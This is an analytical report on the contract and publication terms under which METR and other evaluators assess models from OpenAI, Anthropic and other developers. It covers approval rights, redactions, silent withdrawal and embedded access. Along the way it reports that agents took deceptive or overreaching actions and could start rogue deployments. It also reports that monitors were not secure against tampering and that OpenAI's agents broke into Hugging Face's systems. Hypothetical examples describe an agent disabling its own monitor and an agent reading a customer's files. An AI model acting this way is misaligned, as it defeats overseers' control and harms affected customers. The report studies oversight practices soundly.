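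If the agreement is mutual, the two-year limit may also apply to the evaluator's secrets. Private test questions that OpenAI saw in March 2026 would then lose their contractual protection in March 2028 unless they were trade secrets. A company that sells its tests could show this fairly easily, but a non-profit that gives its results away might find it harder to show that secrecy has economic value for it.

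In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR could read the model's reasoning only through a connection that lacked zero data retention, the setting under which OpenAI keeps no copy of an evaluator's prompts or the model's answers. METR did not report any misuse, but the protection of any test material sent through that connection depended on OpenAI's conduct and any unpublished contract terms.

### OpenAI's reasons for approving publications

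OpenAI says in its post that NDAs let it share non-public information that evaluators need. It says it reviews and approves what they publish "to ensure both confidentiality and factual accuracy". It lists several examples of work that passed this review, including METR's report on GPT-5, Irregular's assessment of the same model, and a report on the earlier o1 model by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

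The first half of the argument is convincing, because an evaluator that promised no confidentiality would be shown less. METR itself considers it reasonable for developers to check reports for accidentally released sensitive intellectual property. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Transformer in *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that increased access and better methods had made the GPT-5 evaluation more meaningful than those of past models.

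These reasons do not explain why the approval right is so broad. A redaction right would protect confidential passages. A right to comment before publication would catch most factual errors, and if the two sides still disagreed about a fact, the evaluator could print OpenAI's objection in the report. The publication excerpt does not limit approval to either purpose, so unless an unpublished clause prevents it, OpenAI could lawfully refuse an accurate report that contained no secrets. There is no public evidence that it has done so, but a suppressed report would be hard to detect because the evaluator would need permission to reveal its findings and perhaps even to describe the dispute.

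Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers generally have this control over external evaluation. They hold the models, data and logs that evaluators need, so they largely decide what outsiders test and what the public learns. OpenAI's excerpts are unusual mainly because they are public.

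### METR's experience in 2025

METR's 2025 reports give some idea of how OpenAI used its power. One concerned gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to download and modify. Before release, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain the model to provide dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, and it asked METR and others to review the design of these experiments. METR made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI incorporated nine. METR said its NDA required it to submit its write-up to OpenAI for approval.

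OpenAI's review led to one material edit. METR had urged OpenAI to give clear criteria for deciding when a model reached "High" capability, the risk level at issue in the experiments. When discussing OpenAI's response, METR originally mentioned differences between the published paper on the experiments and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because it considers the contents of pre-release drafts confidential.

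The edit left in place the criticism in METR's published review that OpenAI had published neither clear criteria nor a justification for them. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds, but did not share them. Readers therefore received an unfavourable finding without some of the evidence about how OpenAI had responded to it. Both Supplier-style secrecy and the Researcher text could justify the edit, but for different lengths of time. An unpublished draft falls under the confidentiality excerpt's general wording on research, and releasing the final paper does not make the draft public. Under the Researcher excerpt, METR could restore the reference two years after it received the draft, unless the contents were a trade secret.

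The GPT-5 report, published in August 2025, went through a similar review, and METR attached a "Note on independence" to it. In a LessWrong comment, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions: details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August. Sato repeated that the conclusions and tone were unaffected, and called the review reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

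The checklist gathered OpenAI's answers to questions that METR could not settle by testing the model. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), those answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. The report's conclusions therefore rested partly on statements by OpenAI whose exact wording the public could not read.

METR's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, published the same month as OpenAI's excerpts, summarises the equivalent statements in a table. In one, OpenAI assured METR that it had put no direct pressure on the model during training to hide misaligned reasoning. For METR's upper estimate of how capable OpenAI's models might become within six months, the entry reads only that OpenAI "shared confidential information related to our assumptions", so readers have to trust METR's judgement that the information supported the estimate. The report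 does disclose other awkward details. For example, its day-by-day timeline shows that OpenAI warned METR, five days after supplying what became the final checkpoint, that a bug might have affected the results.

The same report contains METR's fullest account of its terms that year. It describes a "standard NDA" and says OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post because of the sensitive information involved. METR and OpenAI informally understood that the review was meant to check for confidentiality and intellectual property issues, not to approve conclusions about safety or risk. But OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, METR warned. METR therefore asked readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

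METR has not said which contract text it signed. It wrote that it could freely publish the parts of the evaluation that depended only on access that had since become public. This resembles the Researcher excerpt's exception for released versions and fits poorly with the Supplier excerpt, which requires written approval for all work product. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also says that METR takes no compensation for these assessments beyond access and usage credit. Both facts suggest an agreement closer to the Researcher text, but the evidence is weak because METR may have negotiated terms that appear in none of the excerpts.

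The informal understanding appears in none of them either. It is narrower than OpenAI's account of its review, which includes factual accuracy, and much narrower than the Supplier's approval condition. METR described nearly the same arrangement in its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the understanding lasted at least until then. METR has not described any way to enforce it.

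## METR's Frontier Risk Report: one set of terms for four developers

OpenAI's right to block METR's conclusions did not extend to a larger project that METR ran in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test internal models and review non-public information, and none of them had the right to approve the public report that followed. Each developer controlled which of its secrets appeared in the report, and could have left partway through without the public learning that it had joined. METR describes these terms in the executive summary of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), mostly in a long footnote. The footnote does not reproduce the text of the agreements, so this is METR's account of them.

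### What the companies shared

The project, which METR calls a pilot, investigated the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers) running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR asked whether agents inside the four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start one. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published the results on 19 May in a report of more than 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

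Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. It also shared information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going. For example, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, companies described their monitoring systems and privately reported incidents in which their agents had misbehaved. METR also drew on information about the models' architecture, which developers guard closely.

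The pilot assessed companies, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically, whether or not a model was about to be released. A release trigger would have been little use here because releasing a model does not make its developer's monitoring practices public, and a company may never release a model it built for internal work. The companies instead decided what METR could disclose.

METR also said little about which models it had tested. By the time the report came out, Anthropic had told the public a good deal about one powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video and transcript from the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, points out that METR did not say whether it had tested this model. METR may have chosen not to say, or Anthropic may not have allowed it to.

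### From a private report to a public one

To see how the terms worked, suppose one of the four companies told METR in March about an agent that had switched off its own monitor to finish a task.

METR first prepared a private report for each company. METR could presumably discuss the incident there in full, since the company already knew about it. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. The company could let METR describe the incident under the company's name, have METR attribute it to an unnamed developer, or remove the incident altogether.

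METR then wrote the industry-wide report. The companies could redact only non-public information about themselves, so METR could freely use its tests of public models and the system cards that developers publish about their models.

One week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a courtesy draft, which it presented as a notice and not a request for approval. During that week, it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to comments. In the example, the company could have told METR that the date of the incident was wrong, but it could not have stopped publication over conclusions it disliked.

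METR had no right to disclose findings from its early work on GPT-4 and Claude outside the labs, and it needed OpenAI's approval for its 2025 reports on the company's models. This practice continued after the pilot. In June 2026, METR again needed OpenAI's approval for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which drew on updated answers to a questionnaire from the pilot.

Even without the approval right, the companies kept considerable influence, because a conclusion is less persuasive when readers cannot see the evidence for it. The architecture information is an example. METR reported that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them out. This matters for safety because a monitor that reads the written reasoning has a better chance of catching a model planning something harmful. METR called the point crucial. The progress report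 states this conclusion for all four companies but gives no technical details that would let an outsider check it.

This is a sensible compromise for a single fact, since the details could help competitors. But the same problem arises often. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and developers, who said that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, and that this leads to disputes and redactions.

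METR told its supporters in June that its access had allowed it to set bounds on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. But it warned in the footnote to the executive summary that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. These statements are compatible because better access can justify a firmer conclusion even while the companies decide how much of the supporting evidence the public may see.

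### Leaving without a trace

Each company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved non-public information for the public report. The private reports came before these approvals, so a company could apparently read METR's findings and then withdraw. METR acknowledged that a company could have done so for any reason.

The four companies named in the report are therefore the ones that stayed. METR does not suggest that other companies joined and left, but its summary does not rule this out. xAI, for instance, has given METR access and tokens (free use of its models) for its work but is not among the four. METR may not have invited xAI, xAI may have declined, or it may have joined and then left. There is no evidence that it left, but under the exit terms an outsider could not tell these three cases apart.

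If METR announced after one assessment that no company had withdrawn, but said nothing after another, readers would infer that a company had withdrawn from the second. METR's confidentiality policy, as METR (2026) described it during the pilot, warns staff that even confirming they lack access to something can reveal information "by exclusion".

The silent exit matters most to readers who want to generalise from these companies to the industry. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November, says its risk work aims to assess near-term loss-of-control risk across the whole industry. If a fifth company had left because its private report was alarming, the published report would have made the industry look safer than METR knew it to be. METR would also have known about a serious problem at a developer and apparently could not have named the developer.

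The exit option has less effect on the findings about the four companies that stayed. It still gave each of them some leverage, since a company could threaten to leave unless METR softened its private report. METR has not reported any such threat, and the leverage would have weakened once a company approved its information.

METR still had good reasons to offer the silent exit. Participation was voluntary and the process had no established template, so a company's lawyers would probably have found it easier to accept a trial that the company could quietly abandon. METR says it also wanted to maintain good relations with the companies. It could have reduced the secrecy by naming the participants at the start while still letting them leave without giving reasons. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists a bare statement that a review took place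 as one option for disclosure. Such a statement would have revealed that a company took part, but not what METR found. Some companies might have refused to join if they had to be named, which would have left METR with a smaller pilot but a clearer record of who took part.

METR tentatively planned a similar process for late 2026, and 80,000 Hours expected it to include any companies willing to take part. A second report would make it harder for a developer to leave unnoticed, because readers would see if one of the original four were missing. They still could not tell whether it had declined to join or had left partway through.

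### The redaction statement and the missing details

In a short redaction statement before the executive summary, METR wrote that, except where the report explicitly noted otherwise, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions" from any participating company. The statement is useful because it lets METR tell readers, without revealing the hidden material, that in its opinion the material would not have changed the result.

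According to the footnote, METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. It could then qualify the redaction statement or add a note elsewhere in the report. METR admits that companies also removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported its key claims, and that it did neither for these removals. Readers therefore cannot count these omissions or tell which company asked for them.

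The table sets out what the published terms allow a reader to detect.

| What is missing | What a reader can see |
|---|---|
| Evidence that METR considered highly relevant to its conclusions | An explicit note or a qualified redaction statement |
| Less important evidence that a company removed | A general admission in the footnote, with no mark where the evidence would have been |
| The name of the company behind an anonymised fact | The fact without the name, with an explicit note only if METR considered the omission highly relevant |
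| An unflattering claim that METR decided not to make | A general admission in the footnote |
| A company that withdrew | Only that the terms allowed companies to withdraw |

Some of METR's main claims were worrying, such as that agents could start small rogue deployments, while others were reassuring, such as its judgement that monitoring the models' reasoning was likely to work. The footnote does not identify which of these claims the removed details supported, so it is hard to know whether those details would have worried or reassured a reader.

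Information can also matter to other people without affecting METR's conclusions. Suppose an agent at one company had read a customer's private files during an unauthorised attempt to finish a task. This might add little to a long report about rogue deployments, especially if METR had better examples, but the customer would want to know. If the incident were left out, readers could not tell from the redaction statement that anything was missing.

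METR had already seen a more transparent method in October 2025, when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that the public version accurately indicated Anthropic's redactions (METR, 2025). Marking each omission in the pilot report would have shown readers how much the companies removed, though a particular mark might sometimes have hinted at the withheld information. METR's later access agreement with Anthropic lets METR publicly question redactions without disclosing what was redacted.

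Some later evidence suggests that METR does not routinely tell readers that redactions were unimportant. In November 2026 it published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR wrote that the redactions included some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk, in a passage quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This was a separate assessment, but because METR was willing to report damaging redactions there, its more favourable statement in May is easier to believe.

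Readers of the May report still have to trust METR's judgement about what was important. Ajeya Cotra helped lead the pilot. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a later essay giving her personal views, Cotra (2026) argues that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. She also points out that researchers have not agreed on methods for testing whether more capable systems would try to weaken human control or take over. Without agreed methods, two competent evaluators could disagree about whether a missing piece of evidence was important, and outsiders would have no way to judge between them.

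### Unflattering claims and good relations

METR also chose on its own initiative to leave out some unflattering claims that it considered "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main findings. Read literally, this means that each omitted claim was both poorly supported and marginal, and a careful author might cut such a claim from any report.

The admission matters more because METR made it in a passage about how its need for strong working relationships with companies had affected the pilot. METR did not say how many claims it had dropped, or whether it had held favourable claims to the same standard. If it kept weak favourable claims but dropped weak unfavourable ones, the report would make the companies look somewhat too good, even if everything in it were true.

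The same concern affected how METR handled redactions. It set a relatively high bar for pushing back on them, so it probably accepted some that it would otherwise have disputed. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. The June progress report, for instance, describes the monitoring systems as being of "variable quality" but does not rank the companies. A ranking would have helped a regulator decide which company to inspect first, but it would also have given the lowest-ranked company a reason not to take part again.

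METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, so the companies' influence comes mainly from their control over access. One reader commented under the executive summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That is probably right while participation is voluntary, although a company that refused might attract suspicion if its competitors had all agreed.

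METR published serious criticism despite this pressure. It reported that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks, and that the companies' monitoring systems were not secure against tampering or deception. It also named Anthropic in describing specific weaknesses. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside the company, acting in place of a misbehaving model, and got past existing monitors with modest effort, although METR judged that current models would find this very hard. But an Anthropic employee had initiated that exercise separately from the pilot, so it is weak evidence that the pilot's terms would have led to equally specific criticism of a company that had not volunteered for it.

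### Duration and mutuality

METR's executive summary does not say how long its confidentiality duties last. Its description of the agreements mentions no fixed term, no event that would end the duties, and no trade-secret exception. A company's approval allowed METR to publish a particular fact, and the safest assumption is that METR must keep the rest confidential until the company agrees to release it or an unpublished clause ends the duty. Details that companies removed in 2026 may therefore stay secret long after the models are obsolete.

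The approved information came out fairly quickly, about nine weeks after the assessment window closed. Speed mattered because METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

METR also does not say in the executive summary whether the companies owed it any secrecy in return. METR had test material worth protecting, since its assessment drew on four of its own benchmarks and eight open-ended challenge tasks. The courtesy draft needed protection too, because all four companies received it before the public did, and each could presumably read what the other three had agreed to disclose. The companies may have promised to keep the draft confidential, but METR does not mention such a promise in the summary. It also does not explain whether a company could publish its own private report or quote only the favourable parts.

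The four contracts may also differ on duration and on METR's test materials. METR describes the publication terms as common to its pilot agreements, but Neal & Leroy refer to negotiation, and a company could have secured its own clause on either point without changing the terms METR describes.

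## Anthropic's three levels of evaluator access

In February and March 2026, METR was writing a review that Anthropic could block. During the same months, it was gathering evidence for a separate report that none of the four companies could block. In October 2026, Anthropic gave up the power to block publication of METR's new work inside the company and announced three levels of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators on the lowest level still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

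### Commenting on redactions without revealing them

Anthropic's risk reports explain how dangerous the company believes its models are, and why. In the first one METR reviewed, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic sent METR the full draft with its planned redactions in August 2025, and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions without revealing the redacted material.

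METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the redactions as relatively small but does not count them. They covered how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how its model generations differ, and the state of its internal research. METR thought the redactions were justified on balance, but asked Anthropic to summarise the hidden evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. Anthropic then added to the public report that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Readers could then see what kind of evidence METR had relied on, though the figure itself was not published.

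METR also could not publish Anthropic's answers to an assurance checklist like the one OpenAI had completed, though it could describe how one answer changed. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Such pressure can teach a model to keep its misbehaviour out of its written reasoning.

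According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic withheld five passages from the public report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and it would have added "operational security" to the reason for the public safety redaction. It accepted all five redactions but thought Anthropic could release some of the information in one passage with little downside. METR could not have made these small corrections from the public version alone.

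METR did not examine whether Anthropic should have published facts that it shared only in private correspondence. Readers can't see these omissions the way they can see redactions. Anthropic can also word the public version differently from the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example from the August 2026 risk report. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

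### A veto over METR's reviews

Anthropic checked METR's reviews of October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026 before publication, under what METR calls a "mutual nondisclosure agreement". In 2025 the two organisations had an informal understanding, like the one METR had with OpenAI, that Anthropic would check only for leaks. Both 2026 reviews disclosed that Anthropic could also veto publication because the two organisations were still piloting the process.

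There is no sign that Anthropic used the veto to soften the reviews. Anthropic made no changes to the text of the 2025 review. In March 2026, METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. METR reported that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing detail.

The May review is a better test of Anthropic's restraint because METR was harsher in it, and Anthropic still redacted nothing. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepts the conclusion but calls Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. The lowest probability an employee could choose on the survey's crucial question was "<50% chance". Anthropic had also reported that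 no participant believed the model met the threshold, but METR revealed from private correspondence that one participant had never directly answered the question.

Throughout the 2026 reviews, Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the reports. This made the veto harder to use, because outsiders would have known that METR had at least begun any review Anthropic blocked, and could have asked where it was. A company that withdrew from the four-developer pilot would not have faced that question.

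METR also published its original assessments alongside versions updated for Anthropic's revisions. For Opus 4.6, the revisions led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones, and METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original assessment. In 2025, METR published only the last version and noted in a footnote that an earlier draft contained more criticisms. Publishing both lets readers see what the reviewer objected to before the developer responded.

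METR wrote in both 2026 reviews that it wanted future publication reviews to cover redactions only, with no general veto.

### Embedded evaluation and the October negotiations

All of these reviews depended on what Anthropic sent METR and how it answered METR's questions. For the 2025 report, METR wanted to test whether the company's checklist answers were accurate, so it asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview by the time it published. An embedded evaluator can look through the developer's systems directly, so it has less need to know in advance what to ask for.

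In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing evaluators into AI companies and giving them the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence". At the end of the month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that includes independent evaluation but does not explain how it should work. By then, more than 200 researchers had signed an open letter with their own conditions.

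In private, the companies asked for more control than these statements suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that published findings would reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff would take proprietary information to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and limiting evaluators' work for competing developers. One of the sources said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

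Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe "all" of its discussions, which is a partial denial. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models operate and the two sides established a working relationship.

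OpenAI replied that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. This reply leaves open whether OpenAI wanted approval over particular passages or conclusions. It is also hard to reconcile with the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, which require a Supplier to submit its whole work for written approval, though OpenAI may have been describing newer terms.

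Reuters also saw an existing contract with an evaluator, but did not identify either party. The contract can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information in its reports without the developer's consent. Such a ban is ordinary, but if confidential information includes the evaluator's own results, as in OpenAI's Supplier excerpts, the developer can block publication of the findings.

Amodei's promise and Anthropic's position on 5 October would be easiest to reconcile if the company wanted to control only the details, not the "key findings". But Reuters' sources described strict control over what evaluators could publish, and evaluators cannot easily defend a finding if the developer decides which evidence they can include. The sources were anonymous and the draft terms remain private, so it is unclear how far the two positions differed.

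### The arrangement of 15 October

Anthropic announced its new system a few days after the Reuters story. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all of its safety information because some of it is useful to malicious actors or commercially sensitive. Instead, the company would give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

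The table sets out the three levels, mainly as Reuters reported them.

| | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator sees | Material for a narrowly scoped investigation | More information than on the first level | Internal systems, at roughly the level of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams |
| Approval needed to publish? | Yes | No | No |
| What Anthropic may redact | No limit reported; it can refuse the whole text | Some information; categories not reported | Narrowly defined categories |
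| May the evaluator contest redactions publicly? | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
| Who is there | SecureBio | Nobody named | METR |

Publication rights change most between the first and second levels. Suppose an evaluator finds that one of Anthropic's safeguards fails, and learns from internal documents that a training method caused the failure. At the first level, Anthropic could withhold approval to publish, and the public would learn nothing. At the second, the evaluator could report the failure. If Anthropic was entitled to remove the training method from the report and did so, the evaluator could tell readers that it disagreed with the removal. The third level adds little to these rights but makes the evaluator more likely to find the documents.

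SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is on the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and has published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after this review. Details about biological weapons are a good reason for redactions, but Anthropic could remove dangerous passages without having a general right to approve the review. The arrangement gives SecureBio a reason to avoid displeasing Anthropic, which can block the current review and will then decide whether SecureBio moves up a level. Nothing in the public record suggests that SecureBio has softened its work.

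Faculty's level of access is less clear. In September, Anthropic said that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would be the first embedded evaluator. Its work is to include model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic said then that it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report their findings. On 15 October, it listed Accenture among its evaluators, but said that its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Those limits and Anthropic's policy of approving new evaluators' reports suggest that Faculty has the first level of access, but Reuters does not place it on any level. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was only in early discussions.

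Anthropic chooses the evaluators and decides when they may move up a level of access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators with privileged access know "that it comes at a cost", even if nobody says so.

### METR inside Anthropic

Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on risks from misaligned models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison somewhat overstates METR's independence, because a bank cannot choose its regulator or ask it to leave.

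Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic may require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly question them without revealing the withheld information. These terms largely give METR the redaction-only review it asked for in March and are close to what Amodei promised. METR did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, so this description comes from Anthropic.

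Press accounts disagree about whether the exceptions limit what METR's staff can see or only what they can publish. Reuters reported that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture "will remain off limits" to METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says Anthropic may redact customer data, privileged information and "certain" architecture details from METR's reports, and UA.News also describes the three categories as subject to redaction.

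The difference matters most for architecture. In the four-developer pilot, METR used architecture information to conclude that the models had to write out long chains of reasoning. If that information is now off limits, METR would know less about architecture as an embedded evaluator than it did as a visitor in the spring, and it would have to rely on Anthropic's assurances. If Anthropic may only redact the information from what METR publishes, METR can check for itself and publish the conclusion without the technical details. The second reading fits better with Anthropic's stated aim of closing the gap between what it knows and what evaluators know, but this is only weak evidence for it.

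The press accounts mention no fixed term, release trigger or trade-secret exception, and no date on which the access ends. They also don't mention any duty of confidentiality that Anthropic owes METR. METR's earlier agreement with Anthropic was mutual, so Anthropic presumably had some duty to protect METR's information, but METR did not describe that duty or say how long either party's obligations lasted. It is unconfirmed whether the same agreement covers the six embedded staff. They will have confidential work of their own, such as unpublished test tasks and draft findings, and some of it may now be stored on Anthropic's hardware.

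### What METR could publish in November

METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research came out three weeks later, from a separate, 11-week investigation in which Anthropic had broader redaction rights. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post reproduced by the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat that this work was separate from the embedded evaluations and began well before them.

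Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right, and whether a finding depended significantly on redacted information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could share its highest-level conclusions. It also printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

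METR could publish some facts that evaluators' NDAs normally keep secret. It reported that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. It called them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, codenames that Anthropic had supplied in place of its internal ones, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. With these codenames, METR could discuss the models' existence and performance before release without identifying a future product. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and reported that staff who used the most capable internal model believed it made them about 12 times as productive.

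Anthropic redacted the evidence about causes more heavily. METR reported seeing no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but Zvi points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it, so other experts might interpret it differently if they could see it.

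McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. The safety argument for withholding research methods is serious, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how many of them safety alone would justify. McCandlish said the company was still weighing the benefits and drawbacks.

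It is uncertain whether the October terms would have let METR publish more. An analysis of research bottlenecks does not obviously fall under customer data, legal privilege or model architecture, so if Anthropic could redact only those categories, it would have had to leave much of the analysis in. But CNA presents the three as examples, and Anthropic described information about compute and training as commercially sensitive in its October post. If the full agreement has a category for either, that category could cover much of the evidence about what makes Anthropic's research faster. METR's list of posts, *Updates*, includes two reviews of the August risk report, dated 20 October and 5 November, but does not identify any post up to 5 November as the embedded team's work.

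## OpenAI's on-site assessors, July to November 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI twice let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, work on its premises. In November it agreed to further assessments with four organisations. Before the summer visits, OpenAI had mostly worked with evaluators remotely. For its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, METR used the model through an API, a connection for sending prompts from outside, and OpenAI sent METR a setup guide and written answers to questions. Researchers on site can also read code and talk to staff, so they learn much more that a developer might want to keep secret. OpenAI's terms for handling such information changed considerably between July and November.

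### The Hugging Face investigation

In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher investigated. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

The team published its findings in August. It had so much material to review that it handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described in the report as significantly less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote on X that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

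Evaluators cannot always publish this sort of remark. The Supplier terms that OpenAI released in 2025 are broad enough to cover an evaluator's complaints about its own working conditions, so either the Hugging Face team had better terms or OpenAI chose not to object. What OpenAI removed from the report is unconfirmed. The report's candour about methods does not help settle this, because a developer can let evaluators criticise their own work freely and still remove evidence about itself.

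### The summer pilot

METR and Redwood also each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August for a pilot review of its internal system for monitoring AI agents. The two could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, gives the main terms.

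OpenAI received a 61-page internal report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from what they published, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions.

The agreement to write only a summary probably kept more from the public than the redactions did. The evaluators had agreed in advance to leave out most of the detail, so OpenAI could keep it private without asking for its removal or giving a reason.

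The ban on disclosing redactions affects how far readers can rely on the summary. In the four-developer pilot earlier in the year, METR could tell readers that nothing important to its conclusions was missing. If OpenAI had removed an important qualification from the October summary, METR and Redwood could not have warned readers on their own initiative. They did disclose the restriction, and said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

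Weeks before the summary came out, OpenAI told Reuters that it normally lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. The pilot's terms dated from the summer, so OpenAI may have changed its approach before it spoke to Reuters. It may also have been willing to approve a disclosure if the evaluators asked, since the ban applied only to independent disclosures.

OpenAI also relied on physical controls. Both researchers had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI-issued devices that never left the building, so they had little material to return or destroy when the work ended. But evaluators who leave without their notes may be unable to check a disputed point later, though it is unconfirmed whether METR and Redwood kept a copy of the long report.

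### Four agreements in November

On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. It presented the programme partly as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The table lists the terms that the parties or the press have described.

| Assessor | Length | What it may publish | Main limits |
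|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months | Two reports covering its methods, conclusions and limitations | OpenAI may request redactions; information from staff conversations needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |
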